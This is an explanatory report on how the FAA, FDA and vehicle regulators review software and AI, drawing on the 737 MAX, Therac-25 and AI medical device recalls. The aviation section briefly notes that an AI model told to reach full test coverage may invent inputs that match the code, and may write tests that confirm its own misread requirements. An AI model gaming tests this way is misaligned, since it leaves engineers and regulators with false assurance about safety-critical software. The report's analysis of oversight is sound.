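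The FAA circular describes five tool qualification levels, based on how engineers use the tool and how it could affect the finished software. A code generator whose output goes into level A software without separate checking needs the strictest level, TQL-1. For level D software, the same generator needs only TQL-4. A tool that only checks code can miss an error but cannot insert one, so it usually needs TQL-5, the least strict level, and sometimes TQL-4.

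For Level A software, engineers must separately verify any machine instructions that the compiler adds and that they cannot trace back to the source code. A compiler can turn one line of source code into several instructions, some of which may have no obvious counterpart in the source. Hayhurst cites an estimate that tests that run every source statement in a modern program may run 75% or less of its object code.

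The 2017 circular does not mention code written by AI, but its reasoning can be applied to such code. A company could treat a language model like a new programmer whose work nobody trusts yet. People would review the code, trace each part to a requirement, and test it to the coverage required for its software level. The model would then not need to be qualified, because no step would rely on its output being correct.

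If the company instead trusted the model and dropped some of those checks, the model would count as a code generator and would need TQL-1 for level A software. Its developer would have to state in advance what the model does and verify that it does so reliably. This is hard because the model can answer the same request in different ways and its developer did not design its behavior line by line.

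If an AI model writes both the code and the tests, it may repeat the same misreading of a requirement in both, so that the tests confirm the wrong code. Independence is meant to prevent this. A model told to raise coverage to 100% may also read the code and invent inputs to match, which DO-178C does not accept. A company using AI for both jobs would need another way to keep the checking separate, and having a person approve the tests without reading them would not be enough.

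Aviation regulators review some software that outputs only text, through a process called tool qualification. They decide which software to review by checking whether anyone will catch a mistake in its output before it reaches the aircraft.

### The 737 MAX accidents

Two Boeing 737 MAX crashes, in October 2018 and March 2019, killed 346 people and exposed a weakness in the first steps of this process. Both involved the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), a software function in the plane's flight control computers.

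The MAX has larger engines than earlier 737s, mounted farther forward. When the angle of attack, the angle between the wing and the oncoming air, was unusually high, the engines' position made it too easy for the pilots to raise the nose further. When the flaps were up and the autopilot was off, MCAS compensated by automatically moving the horizontal stabilizer, the small wing at the tail, to push the nose down. The aircraft had two angle-of-attack sensors, but MCAS used only one at a time.

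On October 29, 2018, one of those sensors gave readings about 20 degrees too high on Lion Air flight 610 from Jakarta. MCAS pushed the nose down, the captain raised it, and MCAS pushed it down again a few seconds later. This happened more than 20 times before the aircraft dived into the Java Sea, killing all 189 people aboard. On March 10, 2019, Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 received false readings from a sensor shortly after leaving Addis Ababa. Its pilots switched off the stabilizer's electric motor, as Boeing had advised after the first crash, but they were flying too fast to move the stabilizer by hand. They turned the power back on, MCAS pushed the nose down again, and the aircraft crashed, killing all 157 people aboard.

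The day before the Lion Air crash, a different crew flew the same aircraft with the same fault. With a third pilot in the cockpit, they switched off the stabilizer motor and landed safely. Pilots could therefore stop the hazard, but they could not be relied on to do so.

Boeing's functional hazard assessment assumed that pilots would respond correctly to unintended MCAS activation in normal flight, and classified it as major, two categories below catastrophic. FAA rules prohibit a single fault from causing a catastrophic failure but allow one to cause a major failure, so a design that depended on one sensor was acceptable on paper.

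The assumption about pilots had little support. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) reported in September 2019 that Boeing had tested unintended activation in a simulator without simulating the sensor fault that could cause it, so the test pilots had to deal only with a moving stabilizer. The pilots on the accident flights also had to deal with a control column that shook to warn of a stall and messages that their speed and altitude readings disagreed. The final report of the House transportation committee, in September 2020, described a Boeing simulator test in which a pilot took more than 10 seconds to respond, compared with the usual assumption of about four, and called the result catastrophic.

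Boeing first intended MCAS for rare high-speed maneuvers, but during development extended it to low speeds, where it could move the stabilizer about four times as far in one step. The pilots' manuals did not mention MCAS because Boeing had asked the FAA to leave it out.

US law lets the FAA delegate certification work to a manufacturer's own employees. The FAA delegated much of the work on the MAX to Boeing, eventually including approval of the safety assessment that covered MCAS. An international panel of regulators that reviewed the certification in 2019 concluded that the FAA had known too little about MCAS to judge Boeing's work independently. In January 2021, Boeing admitted that two of its pilots had deceived the FAA's training specialists about MCAS, and agreed to pay more than $2.5 billion to settle a criminal charge of conspiring to defraud the agency.

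MCAS did what its requirements specified, so more coverage testing would not have prevented the crashes. The crashes fit Leveson's observation that the fault usually lies in the requirements rather than in the code. They also complicate the argument that safety review belongs with software that controls machinery, because MCAS controlled machinery and went through that review.

The FAA grounded the MAX in March 2019 and allowed it to fly again in November 2020, after Boeing changed the software. MCAS now compares the readings from both sensors and shuts off if they differ by more than 5.5 degrees. It acts once per event instead of repeatedly, and the pilots can always overcome it by pulling on the control column. Pilots must also train in a simulator for an MCAS failure.

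Congress passed the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act in December 2020. The act gives the FAA more control over which company employees act on the agency's behalf. It also stops the FAA from delegating decisions on critical design features until it has reviewed the assumptions about how people will behave. Section 115 covers how manufacturers document failures and the time pilots need to respond to them, and the FAA implemented it in its 2024 guidance.

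When a safety case depends on the crew responding to a problem, manufacturers should now verify, under the guidance, that the aircraft will show the problem, that pilots will recognize it, and that they can be expected to respond correctly and in time. Manufacturers should consult pilots and human behavior specialists, and may have to confirm their conclusions in a simulator. If pilots might not respond as expected, the manufacturer has to consider the consequences and decide whether the design must change.

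In 2014, before either crash, the NTSB recommended that the FAA train its engineers to make sure manufacturers identified and justified the assumptions behind new technology. The FAA says it answered this recommendation with the guidance issued alongside the 2024 rule.

The FAA does not consider it feasible to calculate the probability that a crew will make a mistake. Instead, an analysis may assume that pilots will respond successfully to a warning if they can recognize it and their workload is not excessive. The analysis can therefore combine a calculated failure rate of 1 in a billion for the aircraft's parts with a yes-or-no judgment about the pilots' response.

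### A fault that leaves the pilots in control

The FAA had to make such a judgment about another version of the MAX, the 737 MAX 10, after delaying its certification in late September 2026 over a fault in the flight computers of some MAX aircraft. When pilots abandon a landing and climb away, an automated navigation function can become unavailable during certain procedures, which adds to their work at a critical time. The FAA's review board decided that this was not a safety concern (Ryan, 2026, *FAA Clears 737 MAX Software Issue*). The agency said that pilots keep full control and that "the indications to the flight crew are clear and unambiguous".

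Like Boeing's original assessment of MCAS, this finding relies on the pilots to handle the fault, but the faults are very different. If the navigation function stops working, the crew must do its work by hand. When MCAS malfunctioned, it moved the stabilizer against the crew, who had to work out what was happening while the aircraft was descending. Because of this difference, the functional hazard assessment treats loss of a function separately from malfunction.

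The FAA's two stated grounds also match the checks in its 2024 guidance, which cover whether pilots will notice the problem and whether they can deal with it. The FAA did not give the severity category or the evidence in its brief statement. Under the guidance, a slight increase in workload would make the fault minor, and a significant one would make it major.

Boeing is preparing a permanent software change and has given airlines procedures to use in the meantime. By July the MAX 10 had completed 976 test flights and more than 2,060 hours in the air, Ryan reports. That is enough testing to find many faults, but observing a failure rate of 1 in a billion hours would take about half a million times as many hours.

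### Why machine learning fits badly

DO-178C assumes that people decide what a program should do and then write instructions that do it. In machine learning, developers instead choose examples and a training procedure, and the procedure adjusts a large set of numbers until the model's outputs match the examples well enough.

Traceability is the first property lost when software uses a trained model. Engineers can write a requirement such as "detect the center line of the runway", but no single number in the model implements it. Tracing a number back leads to the training data rather than to a requirement.

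Structural coverage is used to help show that software has no unintended behavior, but it can no longer do this for neural networks and so also loses most of its value. A typical neural network consists largely of multiplications and additions that run for every input, with few decisions such as "(A and B) or C". A test with one photograph of a runway might run nearly every statement in the code, yet engineers would learn almost nothing about how the network handles fog or a wet surface.

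These problems are less severe for software whose failure would have only minor effects. *Toward Certification of Machine-Learning Systems for Low Criticality Airborne Applications* (2022) found that a machine learning component could meet the level D objectives despite "major incompatibilities" with traditional development. Level D has 26 objectives and does not require structural coverage, so the result does not extend to the levels where a failure could kill people.

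*Towards Comprehensive Safety Assurance of a DAL A AI/ML-based Runway Alignment System* (Paul, Prince and colleagues, 2026), an FAA-sponsored study by engineers at GE, describes a hypothetical system that keeps an aircraft in the middle of the runway after touchdown. Cameras on the nose and wings photograph the runway, neural networks estimate how far the aircraft is from the center line and which way it is pointing, and the autopilot steers. Although the networks produce only numbers, the engineers assumed level A for the system to test their method as severely as possible.

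The Overarching Properties approach replaces the list of objectives with an argument that the system has three properties. Intent means the specified behavior is what people actually need. Correctness means the system behaves as specified under foreseeable conditions. Innocuity means any part of the system not required for the specified behavior does no unacceptable harm. Intent addresses the kind of failure seen in MCAS, because engineers must defend the requirements as well as the code. The approach also leaves more to judgment, since an argument is harder to audit than a checklist.

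Paul and colleagues write that analyzing a model in isolation is not enough for safety-critical use, and that the safety argument must connect the model's accuracy and training data to the hazards of the whole aircraft. This supports Ng's and Howard's view that a model's safety cannot be judged apart from its application. But the model must still be examined, because its training data and behavior are part of the evidence.

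As of July 2026, the FAA had no general standard for approving machine learning in aircraft. According to the GE study, which does not represent FAA policy, existing standards may not be adequate, and the FAA and NASA are considering the Overarching Properties as a basis for an alternative. In the meantime, the FAA can handle individual projects through issue papers, which record how a manufacturer will deal with a new kind of technology. In 2023, Ocker described how the FAA was trying out issue papers for equipment that uses AI, so that problems would come up during development instead of at installation.

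The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) has moved further toward general rules. It introduced the idea of learning assurance, in which developers provide evidence that the training data are correct and complete and that the model performs well on data not used in training. In November 2025, EASA opened a consultation on its first regulatory proposal for AI in aviation.

Both agencies may eventually rely on an industry standard, as they do with DO-178C. The standards bodies SAE and EUROCAE have been jointly drafting one, called ARP6983 in the United States and ED-324 in Europe. An undated glossary by The Air Current, an aviation news service, lists it as still in development. The standard's first version will cover only models that are trained by supervised learning, in which every example comes with the correct answer, and that stop learning before they enter service. A runway detector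 trained on labeled photographs could qualify, but a large language model would not, because most of its training consists of predicting unlabeled text.

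## How the FDA reviews software in medical devices

Like the FAA, the FDA reviews software as part of the product it works in, though some medical products are only software. A radiation machine from the 1980s is the best-known example of why reviewers cannot judge code by itself.

### The Therac-25

The Therac-25 treated cancer with a beam of electrons. Atomic Energy of Canada Limited (AECL), a company owned by the Canadian government, built the machine, and hospitals installed eleven of them. Between June 1985 and January 1987, these machines gave six patients massive radiation overdoses, which *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents* (Leveson and Turner, 1993) describes in detail. Three of the patients died from the overdose or its complications.

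The machine had two modes. For shallow tumors, magnets spread a weak electron beam over the treatment area. For deeper tumors, a beam about 100 times as strong struck a target that turned it into X-rays, and a filter evened them out. A turntable moved the right equipment into the beam's path. The hazard was that the strong beam could come on with the turntable in the wrong position.

An earlier model, the Therac-20, had protective circuits and mechanical interlocks that kept the beam off when something was out of place, whatever the computer did. AECL left many of these out of the Therac-25 and relied on software checks instead. One programmer wrote the software over several years, starting from an older machine's code. AECL excluded programming errors from its March 1983 safety analysis, on the grounds that testing had reduced them. It put the probability of the computer selecting the wrong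 energy at 1 in 100 billion, without giving a reason.

On March 21, 1986, the operator of a radiation therapy machine in Tyler, Texas, typed "x" for X-rays when she meant "e" for electrons. She moved the cursor up, corrected the letter and returned to the bottom of the screen within eight seconds. The machine needed about eight seconds to set the magnets that steer the beam. The program was supposed to check for edits during that time, but a misplaced instruction made it stop after the first check. The turntable moved to the electron position, but the beam kept its X-ray settings. The patient should have received 180 rads, a unit of absorbed radiation. Later simulations suggested he received 16,500 to 25,000 rads in less than a second. He died five months later. In April, another patient at the same center received a fatal overdose after the same operator made the same quick correction.

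A different fault caused the last accident, in Yakima, Washington. The program checked the turntable only when a counter was not zero. The counter went up by one on each pass but could not exceed 255, so on every 256th pass it returned to zero and the program skipped the check. The operator gave the "set" command just as the counter returned to zero. The beam came on with no target in its path, and the patient received perhaps 8,000 to 10,000 rads instead of 86.

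The text on the screen also contributed to the injuries. In Hamilton, Ontario, in July 1985, the machine stopped and displayed "no dose", so the operator pressed the key to proceed, and did so again after each of the next three stops. An AECL technician later estimated that the patient had received 13,000 to 17,000 rads. In Tyler, the screen displayed "Malfunction 54", which the manual did not explain, and showed a dose of 6 units out of 202. The operator pressed the same key, and the beam struck the patient again as he was getting up. Error messages were so common, and usually so harmless, that operators had stopped worrying about them.

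The Therac-20 contained the same editing fault and injured nobody. At a radiation therapy school in Chicago, fuses blew as often as three times a week when new students practiced on the machine. After hearing about the Tyler accidents, Frank Borger, a physicist there, traced the blown fuses to the students' unusual ways of editing the screen. The independent circuits had kept the beam off every time. Someone inspecting only the code would have found the same mistake in both machines, but would not have known that it could kill a patient only on the Therac-25.

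AECL missed several chances to fix the problem. After the Hamilton accident, a consultant recommended a device to check the turntable independently of the computer. AECL improved the turntable's switches instead and told hospitals that the machine was now at least 100,000 times safer, although the company had not established the cause of the accident. When staff in Yakima reported a suspicious burn a few months later, a year before the fatal accident there, AECL replied that the machine could not have caused it. The hospital accepted this, partly because of the claimed improvement.

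The FDA had required only a premarket notification for the Therac-25, meaning that AECL had to show that the machine was substantially equivalent to a product already on sale. The agency first heard about the Tyler accidents from the Texas health department, and on May 2, 1986, it declared the machine defective. By then AECL had written to hospitals telling them to remove the cursor-up key and tape over its contacts, but the FDA objected that the letter described neither the defect nor the hazard. The FDA and AECL were still negotiating a full repair plan when the sixth overdose happened, and in February 1987 the FDA had AECL advise hospitals to stop routine treatment. The approved plan contained more than 20 changes, including a sensor that tracked the turntable independently and a circuit that shut off the beam after a single excessive pulse.

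An FDA official wrote during the negotiations that the agency could not possibly find every way the software might fail. With the independent circuit, no one had to find them all, because the circuit would stop an overdose whatever its cause.

Leveson and Turner note that the Therac-25 was unusual in involving coding errors rather than faulty requirements. The industry did not settle on hardware backups as the answer. Leveson writes in *The Therac-25*, a 30-year retrospective, that software often controls the hardware backups that still exist.

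### When software is a device

US law defines a medical device largely by its intended use, so software is a device if its maker intends it to diagnose, treat or prevent disease. The FDA infers the intended use from labels, advertising and the maker's other statements, so two programs with similar code can have different legal status.

Congress narrowed the definition of a medical device in 2016. The Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* (2026) lists the exclusions: software for hospital administration, healthy lifestyles, patient records, and the storage or display of certain data, as well as some software that advises health professionals. Dexcom, which makes glucose sensors, added a generative AI feature in 2024 that analyzes users' data and offers wellness recommendations. According to MedTech Dive, the company said the feature needed no FDA submission.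 DreaMed's Advisor Pro did need authorization because it recommends insulin doses.

Foundation models usually fall outside the definition of a medical device because their developers do not generally intend them for use as devices, although other companies may adapt them into products that are, according to the FDA's *Total Product Lifecycle Considerations for Generative AI-Enabled Devices* (2024). A company that built an insulin adviser on a foundation model would have to submit the adviser to the FDA, but the model's developer would not have to submit the model.

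This is close to what Ng and Arkoudas recommend, since review begins when somebody chooses a medical purpose. But a company can avoid review by not claiming such a purpose, even if millions of its customers use its software for one. Suzanne Levy Friedman, a lawyer who advises device makers, told MedTech Dive that most generative AI tools now on the market are "dancing around the FDA-regulated space".

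The FDA also distinguishes software in a medical device, such as the firmware that runs an infusion pump, from software as a medical device, which serves a medical purpose without being part of a hardware device. Advisor Pro and Tidepool Loop are both software as a medical device, although only Tidepool Loop sends commands to a pump.

### Three classes and three routes to market

The FDA sorts devices into three classes by risk. Class I devices, such as bandages, are low-risk, and most need no review before sale. Class II devices carry moderate risk, and Class III devices, such as implanted pacemakers, carry high risk. Makers of devices in every class must register with the agency, report serious injuries and malfunctions, and run a quality system. Class II devices may also have to meet special controls, which are requirements written for one type of device. For example, an insulin controller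 must accept readings only from cleared glucose monitors.

The most common form of premarket review is 510(k) clearance, named after a section of the law. The Therac-25 went through this review. The maker compares its product with a predicate, a similar device already legally on the market. Both must have the same intended use, and any differences in technology must not raise new kinds of questions about safety or effectiveness.

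A new kind of device has no predicate, but if its risk is low or moderate, the maker can request De Novo classification. The FDA then reviews the device itself and decides what controls that type of device needs. Later makers can use the device as a predicate. Class III devices normally need premarket approval, which requires the maker to show, usually with clinical trials, that its own device is safe and effective.

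Automated insulin dosing has gone through all three routes.

| Route | What the maker has to show | Insulin example |
|---|---|---|
| Premarket approval | The device itself is safe and effective | Medtronic MiniMed 670G, 2016 |
| De Novo | General and special controls are enough to manage the risks of a new type | Tandem Control-IQ, 2019 |
| 510(k) | The device is substantially equivalent to one already on sale | Tidepool Loop, 2023 |

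The MiniMed 670G was the first system in the United States that automatically adjusted a patient's background insulin, and Medtronic tested it in a trial with 123 participants. Three years later, the FDA put Control-IQ, which does a similar job, in Class II because it considered the risks well enough understood. Tidepool could then compare its app with an existing controller. Insulin is as dangerous as it was in 2016, so the lower risk class reflects what the FDA has learned about controlling the risk.

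### What a maker submits

Suppose a company wants FDA clearance for a new insulin controller whose code has a misplaced decimal point that turns 1 unit into 10. *Content of Premarket Submissions for Device Software Functions, Final Guidance* (Fulmer, Paulsen and Deoras, 2023) describes the ten kinds of documentation that the FDA's 2023 guidance on device software asks for. Source code is not one of them, and reviewers mostly examine evidence that the company has looked for mistakes instead of looking for the decimal point themselves.

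The company starts with a risk management file, which should follow ISO 14971, an international standard for medical devices. Engineers list the ways the device could hurt someone, estimate how severe and how likely each harm is, choose controls, and judge the risk that remains. (ISO 14971 calls the drug itself a hazard and an overdose in progress a hazardous situation, which is closer to what Leveson means by a hazard.) One entry might be "patient receives more insulin than needed". Its causes would include a calculation error, a glucose sensor that reads too high, and a command sent twice after a lost connection. The controls might include a maximum dose that the pump enforces itself. For each control, the company has to show in the file where the design includes it and which test proved it works. AECL's 1983 analysis would fail at the first step because it left out programming errors.

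A second standard, IEC 62304, covers how companies develop and maintain medical software. It has three safety classes. Software is Class A if its failure cannot lead to an unacceptable risk of injury, Class B if the injury would not be serious, and Class C if someone could die or be seriously hurt. Class C requires the most work, including a detailed design of each software unit. (These classes are separate from the FDA's Classes I to III, which apply to whole devices.)

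Under the standard as amended in 2015, engineers assume the software will fail, because nobody can calculate a credible probability of failure, but they may take account of safeguards outside the software. The insulin controller would be Class C by itself, but its class might be lower if separate hardware reliably prevented a dangerous dose. By the same reasoning, the Therac-20's software could have had a lower class than the Therac-25's, even with the same fault in both.

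The FDA's scale has two levels, while aviation's has five. Enhanced documentation applies if a software failure could create a probable risk of death or serious injury. Otherwise, basic documentation is enough. Fulmer and colleagues give a forehead thermometer as an example of the basic level and a hospital ventilator as an example of the enhanced level. The company has to assess the risk before counting any safeguards, so a dose limit in the pump would not move the insulin controller down to the basic level. There is also no exception for software that only displays a dose.

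At the basic level, the company supplies full test procedures and results for the complete system but only summarizes the tests of individual parts. At the enhanced level, it must also supply the procedures and results for those parts, and a design specification that shows how the software meets each requirement. The extra detail matters for the decimal-point error because a test of the complete system might use only glucose readings that call for no correction, and so never produce a wrong dose. A test that gives the dose calculation a known input and expects exactly 1 unit would expose the error.

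At both levels, the company must list the known bugs it has not fixed and explain why. It can declare that it follows IEC 62304 instead of submitting some of the documents about its development process. Like DO-178C, the FDA's guidance does not prescribe a development method.

An insulin controller that can connect to the internet also has to meet cybersecurity requirements that Congress passed in 2022. The company's submission must include a plan for finding and fixing vulnerabilities after sale, and the company must maintain processes that give reasonable assurance that the device is secure. An attacker who can send commands to a pump could injure the patient by making it deliver the wrong amount of insulin. In 2019, Medtronic recalled some older MiniMed pumps because someone nearby could connect to them wirelessly and change their settings.

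### Changing an AI model after clearance

The FDA's system assumes that a device will stay much the same after review, and a significant change normally needs a new submission. This suits hardware such as a pump motor better than an AI model, which developers may want to retrain several times a year. In 2019 the FDA proposed a solution, the predetermined change control plan, and Congress wrote it into law in 2022. The company describes which changes it intends to make and how it will test them, and the FDA reviews this plan along with the device. The company can then make those changes without a new submission, as long as the device remains safe and effective.

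Suppose the insulin controller uses a machine learning model to predict a patient's glucose level half an hour ahead. The plan might allow the company to retrain the model on data from new users. It might require each new version to predict at least as accurately as the last on a fixed set of test patients and to miss no more low readings. The maximum dose would stay the same. The company would need a new submission to offer an adult product to young children, because that would change the intended use.

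The FDA issued final guidance on these plans for devices with AI in December 2024 and updated it in August 2025. According to the law firm King & Spalding (2024), a separate draft would extend the plans to devices without AI.

A plan of this kind partly answers the objection that nobody can review software that keeps changing. It works only if the developer can say in advance what will change and can measure whether the changed software performs worse. An insulin model with one numerical output meets both conditions more easily than a chatbot.

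### Recalls and clinical evidence

According to IntuitionLabs' *FDA-Approved AI Medical Devices List* (2026), the FDA's public list of AI-enabled devices had 1,614 entries after its September 4, 2026 update, about three-quarters of them in radiology. The Medical Futurist's *The Current State Of Over 1600 FDA-Approved, AI-Based Medical Devices* reports that none of the devices uses generative AI. In an August 2026 discussion paper, however, the FDA asked for comments on how to review products that do. Nearly all the listed devices took the 510(k) route. In July 2025, when the list had 1,247 devices, the share was 96%, according to FDA Law Blog's *FDA’s Latest Lists for Digital Health Technologies*.

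*Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Ren, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) is the most thorough recent study of how these devices fare after authorization. It covers 903 devices that the FDA authorized between 1995 and August 2024. Companies had recalled 43 of them (4.8%), half of those within about 15 months of authorization.

Companies had recalled 12.1% of the devices that combined software with hardware, but only 2.1% of those that were software alone. This gives some support to the view that review should concentrate on machines. But the study counted recalls rather than injuries, and this comparison does not separate recalls over software from recalls over hardware faults, such as a bad battery or a broken part. Somebody also has to notice a problem before a company can recall a device, and a wrong reading on a screen may be harder to notice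 than a machine that stops.

Companies had also recalled a larger share of the devices with no clinical performance study (7.8%) than of those with one (2.6%). The gap narrowed once the researchers adjusted for other differences. For a typical radiology device with hardware and no reported safety problems, they estimated a 4.9% chance of recall within a year without a clinical study and 3.7% with one. Both estimates are very uncertain, and their ranges overlap almost completely. The statistical method also pulls weak effects toward zero, which is sensible with only 43 recalls but could hide a real difference.

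Ren and colleagues found that recalls were more closely linked to problems with how people used a device than to most technical problems. Companies had recalled 12 of the 31 devices with reported usage problems. Part of the risk came from how people used the devices, as with the Therac-25's error messages.

An earlier study found a stronger link between recalls and a lack of clinical testing. In *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, Lee, Kramer and colleagues (2025) matched 950 devices to the FDA's recall database and found recalls for 60 of them, or 6.3%. The odds of a recall were 2.8 times as high for devices with no reported validation. About 43% of the recalls came within a year of clearance, roughly double the rate for all 510(k) devices, although a device with several recalls was counted several times. The study relied on public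 summaries, so it would have classed a device as unvalidated if its maker had tested it but not reported the testing publicly. It also left out software updates that companies did not label as recalls.

Publicly traded companies made about half of the devices in this study but accounted for 92% of the recalls. Lee and colleagues suggest that investors may push these companies to launch too quickly. Another possibility is that larger companies sell more units, so more people can notice a fault.

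Few of the devices have public evidence that they improve patients' health. *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes* (Abulibdeh, Cajas Ordóñez and colleagues, 2026) looked for trials of every AI device on the market by December 2025. It linked 34 devices (2.5%) to registered trials, and only three of those trials had a main outcome such as survival, serious illness or quality of life. The 2026 recall study's count of 505 devices with clinical performance studies is much higher because most performance studies measure accuracy, such as how often software spots a tumor that radiologists have confirmed. The search for trials depended heavily on trial numbers in the FDA's public summaries, so it probably missed some.

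### Similarity and safety

Critics of the 510(k) route say it tests a device's resemblance to an older device more than its safety. The older device, called the predicate, may itself have reached the market by comparison with a still older one, and so on back to one that nobody tested well. Abulibdeh and colleagues argue that gaps in the evidence pass down these chains. *Reproducibility Before Treatment Decision Rules*, a review of AI tools that analyze plaque in heart arteries, concludes that clearance does not certify clinical benefit, or even that two current products would give comparable results for the same patient. The Therac-25 is an old example of the problem, since it had the same purpose as earlier accelerators but a different way of keeping the beam off.

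The FDA replies that its review covers more than a device's resemblance to an earlier one. It said in a statement quoted in AuntMinnie's *FDA updates its list of AI, machine learning-enabled medical devices* that the listed devices had undergone "a focused review of the devices' overall safety and effectiveness", including whether the studies were suitably diverse. Equivalence also has to cover performance, so a controller that gave ten times the dose of its predicate would fail. The agency receives reports of injuries and malfunctions after devices are sold. Abulibdeh and colleagues acknowledge that a lack of published evidence does not prove a lack of oversight. For software that only measures an organ on a scan, testing accuracy may also be reasonable, since a trial large enough to detect a change in survival could take years.

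Both sides have a point, because the value of a comparison depends on the predicate. The FDA had closely examined Tidepool Loop's device type a few years earlier and set detailed special controls for it. Comparison provides much less assurance for a new image reader whose predicates were never tested in clinical use. The recall studies don't show how often this matters, since neither traced the chains of predicates. Lee and colleagues suggest that the FDA either require testing on new patients before clearance or issue clearances that expire unless the maker produces confirming data. Expiring clearances would let useful products reach patients sooner, but some patients would use products before those data were available.

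## How software in vehicles is overseen

In the United States, the software that steers and brakes a car needs no federal approval, even if the car has no driver, but a program that only displays recommended insulin doses needs the FDA's authorization before sale. How much review software gets therefore depends partly on which agency's law covers it.

### What carmakers certify

Carmakers certify their own vehicles against NHTSA's safety standards, which mostly describe performance that a laboratory can measure from outside. A standard adopted in 2024 requires new cars to brake automatically to avoid hitting a vehicle ahead at up to 62 miles per hour. In tests for false alarms, the car must not brake noticeably on its own as it drives over a steel plate and then between two parked cars. The tests do not examine how the code decides when to brake. Carmakers originally had until September 2029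 to comply, but the agency has moved to give them two more years, according to NHTSA's *Trump’s Transportation Department Extends Automatic Emergency Braking Mandate by Two Years*.

US law requires these standards to be practicable and objective, so that two laboratories testing the same car will get the same result. Stopping distance is easier to test this way than judgment in traffic, and no federal standard yet specifies how an automated driving system must drive. A company can buy an ordinary car that meets every standard and add driverless software without certifying how that software behaves.

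Some states require approval for driverless cars. In California, a company needs a permit from the Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) before its driverless cars can carry the public, and the DMV can restrict or suspend that permit.

### How NHTSA looks for defects

NHTSA's Office of Defects Investigation collects owner complaints, manufacturer reports and news stories. If it sees a pattern, it opens a preliminary evaluation, which may lead to a more detailed engineering analysis and a request for a recall. The agency can order a recall, but manufacturers nearly always agree to one first. If the agency doubts that a recall fixed the problem, it can open a recall query.

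Since 2021, a standing order has also required companies to report certain crashes that involve automated driving or advanced driver assistance. On January 23, 2026, a driverless Waymo car struck a child who had run out from behind a double-parked SUV near a school in Santa Monica, California. Waymo reported that the child's injuries were minor. The company told the agency about the crash the same day and filed the required report on January 28, according to NHTSA (2026). The agency opened an investigation.

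The order covers crashes, so a company need not report a dangerous maneuver that doesn't cause one. In October 2025, NHTSA opened an investigation into Waymo cars that passed school buses while children might have been getting on or off. NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025) lists media reports as the prompt for the investigation.

### Approval before sale under UN rules

The European Union, the United Kingdom, Japan and many other countries use type approval under a 1958 UN agreement that the United States has not joined. A national authority examines a vehicle type before sale, and other countries that apply the same UN regulation accept that authority's approval.

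UN Regulation No. 156 covers software updates. An authority first audits the manufacturer's system for managing updates and issues a certificate valid for up to three years. The manufacturer must then assess whether each update affects anything the authority approved. If it does, the authority must approve the change before the update is released. The FDA's change control plans are also meant to avoid a full review of every update, but the FDA agrees to specific changes in advance, whereas the UN regulation relies on the manufacturer to recognize which updates need approval.

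Regulation No. 157 covers systems that keep a car in its lane on a highway without the driver watching the road. It first allowed them at up to 60 kilometers (37 miles) per hour, and a later amendment raised the limit to 130 (81). The system must give the driver time to take over and must stop the car safely if the driver does not respond. The authority audits the manufacturer's safety analysis and tests the car. Germany approved Mercedes-Benz's Drive Pilot under this regulation in December 2021. UN working groups have since drafted a broader regulation for automated driving, which relies on audits and a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that the system is safe enough.

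An outside examiner can still miss what a manufacturer hides. Volkswagen's diesel cars had software that detected emissions tests and cut pollution only during them. The cars passed European type approval and US emissions certification, which takes place before sale.

### Grading a braking fault under ISO 26262

Most of the detailed engineering rules for car software come from a voluntary standard, ISO 26262, first published in 2011 and revised in 2018. Like the FAA's method, it starts from the harm a malfunction could do. Engineers rate each hazardous event on three scales:

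- Severity runs from S0, no injuries, to S3, injuries that are life-threatening or fatal.
- Exposure is how often the car is in a situation where the fault would be dangerous. It runs from E0 to E4, and E4 covers situations that take up more than about a tenth of driving time.
- Controllability is how likely the driver or other people are to avoid the harm. It runs from C0 to C3, and C3 means that fewer than 90% of drivers could manage it.

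The three ratings together determine an automotive safety integrity level, or ASIL, from A to D, with D the strictest. If each rating is at least 1, adding the three numbers gives the same result as the standard's table. A total of 10 gives D, 9 gives C, 8 gives B and 7 gives A. A lower total requires only ordinary quality management.

Suppose a fault makes a car brake as hard as it can at 70 miles per hour with nothing in front of it. A truck close behind could hit the car and kill people, so the severity is S3. Highway driving is common, so the exposure is E4. The car's driver may not be able to release the brakes, and the truck driver has perhaps a second to react, so the controllability is C3. The total is 10, so preventing this fault is an ASIL D requirement.

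| Fault | Severity | Exposure | Controllability | Level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full braking at highway speed | S3 | E4 | C3 | D |
| Brief, moderate braking at highway speed | S2 | E4 | C2 | B |
| Full braking at highway speed while towing a trailer | S3 | E2 | C3 | B |

The second row shows why engineers often limit how hard and how long an automatic system may brake. The third shows a weakness in rating situations separately, since a team could make almost any fault look unlikely by dividing driving into enough narrow situations. Considering towing separately lowers the level because towing is rare for most cars. The braking function in this example still needs level D, because the highest rating applies.

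At level D, the standard highly recommends the MC/DC testing that aviation requires for its level A. It also suggests a target of less than one random hardware failure that would cause the hazard per 100 million hours. Engineers can divide a level D requirement between two independent parts. For example, they might build both the computer that detects obstacles and a separate brake controller to level B, with the controller ignoring any request that lasts too long. The Therac-20's protective circuits worked on a similar principle.

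In rating controllability, a manufacturer counts on drivers to help prevent harm, much as Boeing did with pilots in its assessment of MCAS. The rating is only as reliable as the evidence about what real drivers can do. An empty robotaxi has no driver to count on, although other road users may still be able to get out of the way.

### Harm when nothing has failed

ISO 26262 deals with malfunctions, including coding errors. But a car may also brake unnecessarily because its radar detects a metal sign over the road and the software classes the sign as a stopped vehicle. The radar is working and the program is doing what its designers specified, but either they didn't foresee the sign or the sensor cannot distinguish it from a truck.

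ISO 21448, published in 2022, covers such cases under the name "safety of the intended functionality". It also covers misuse that designers could reasonably foresee, such as a driver who stops watching the road. Engineers look for conditions that could trigger unsafe behavior, then change the design or restrict where the system may operate. They also test in varied conditions to find dangerous situations that nobody has thought of. Testing cannot show that they have found them all, so the standard requires evidence that the remaining risk is acceptable.

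Recent recalls have included many problems of this kind. In May 2026, for example, Waymo recalled its robotaxis because they might slow down at a flooded road but not stop (NHTSA, *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026*, 2026).

### Tesla's Autopilot recall

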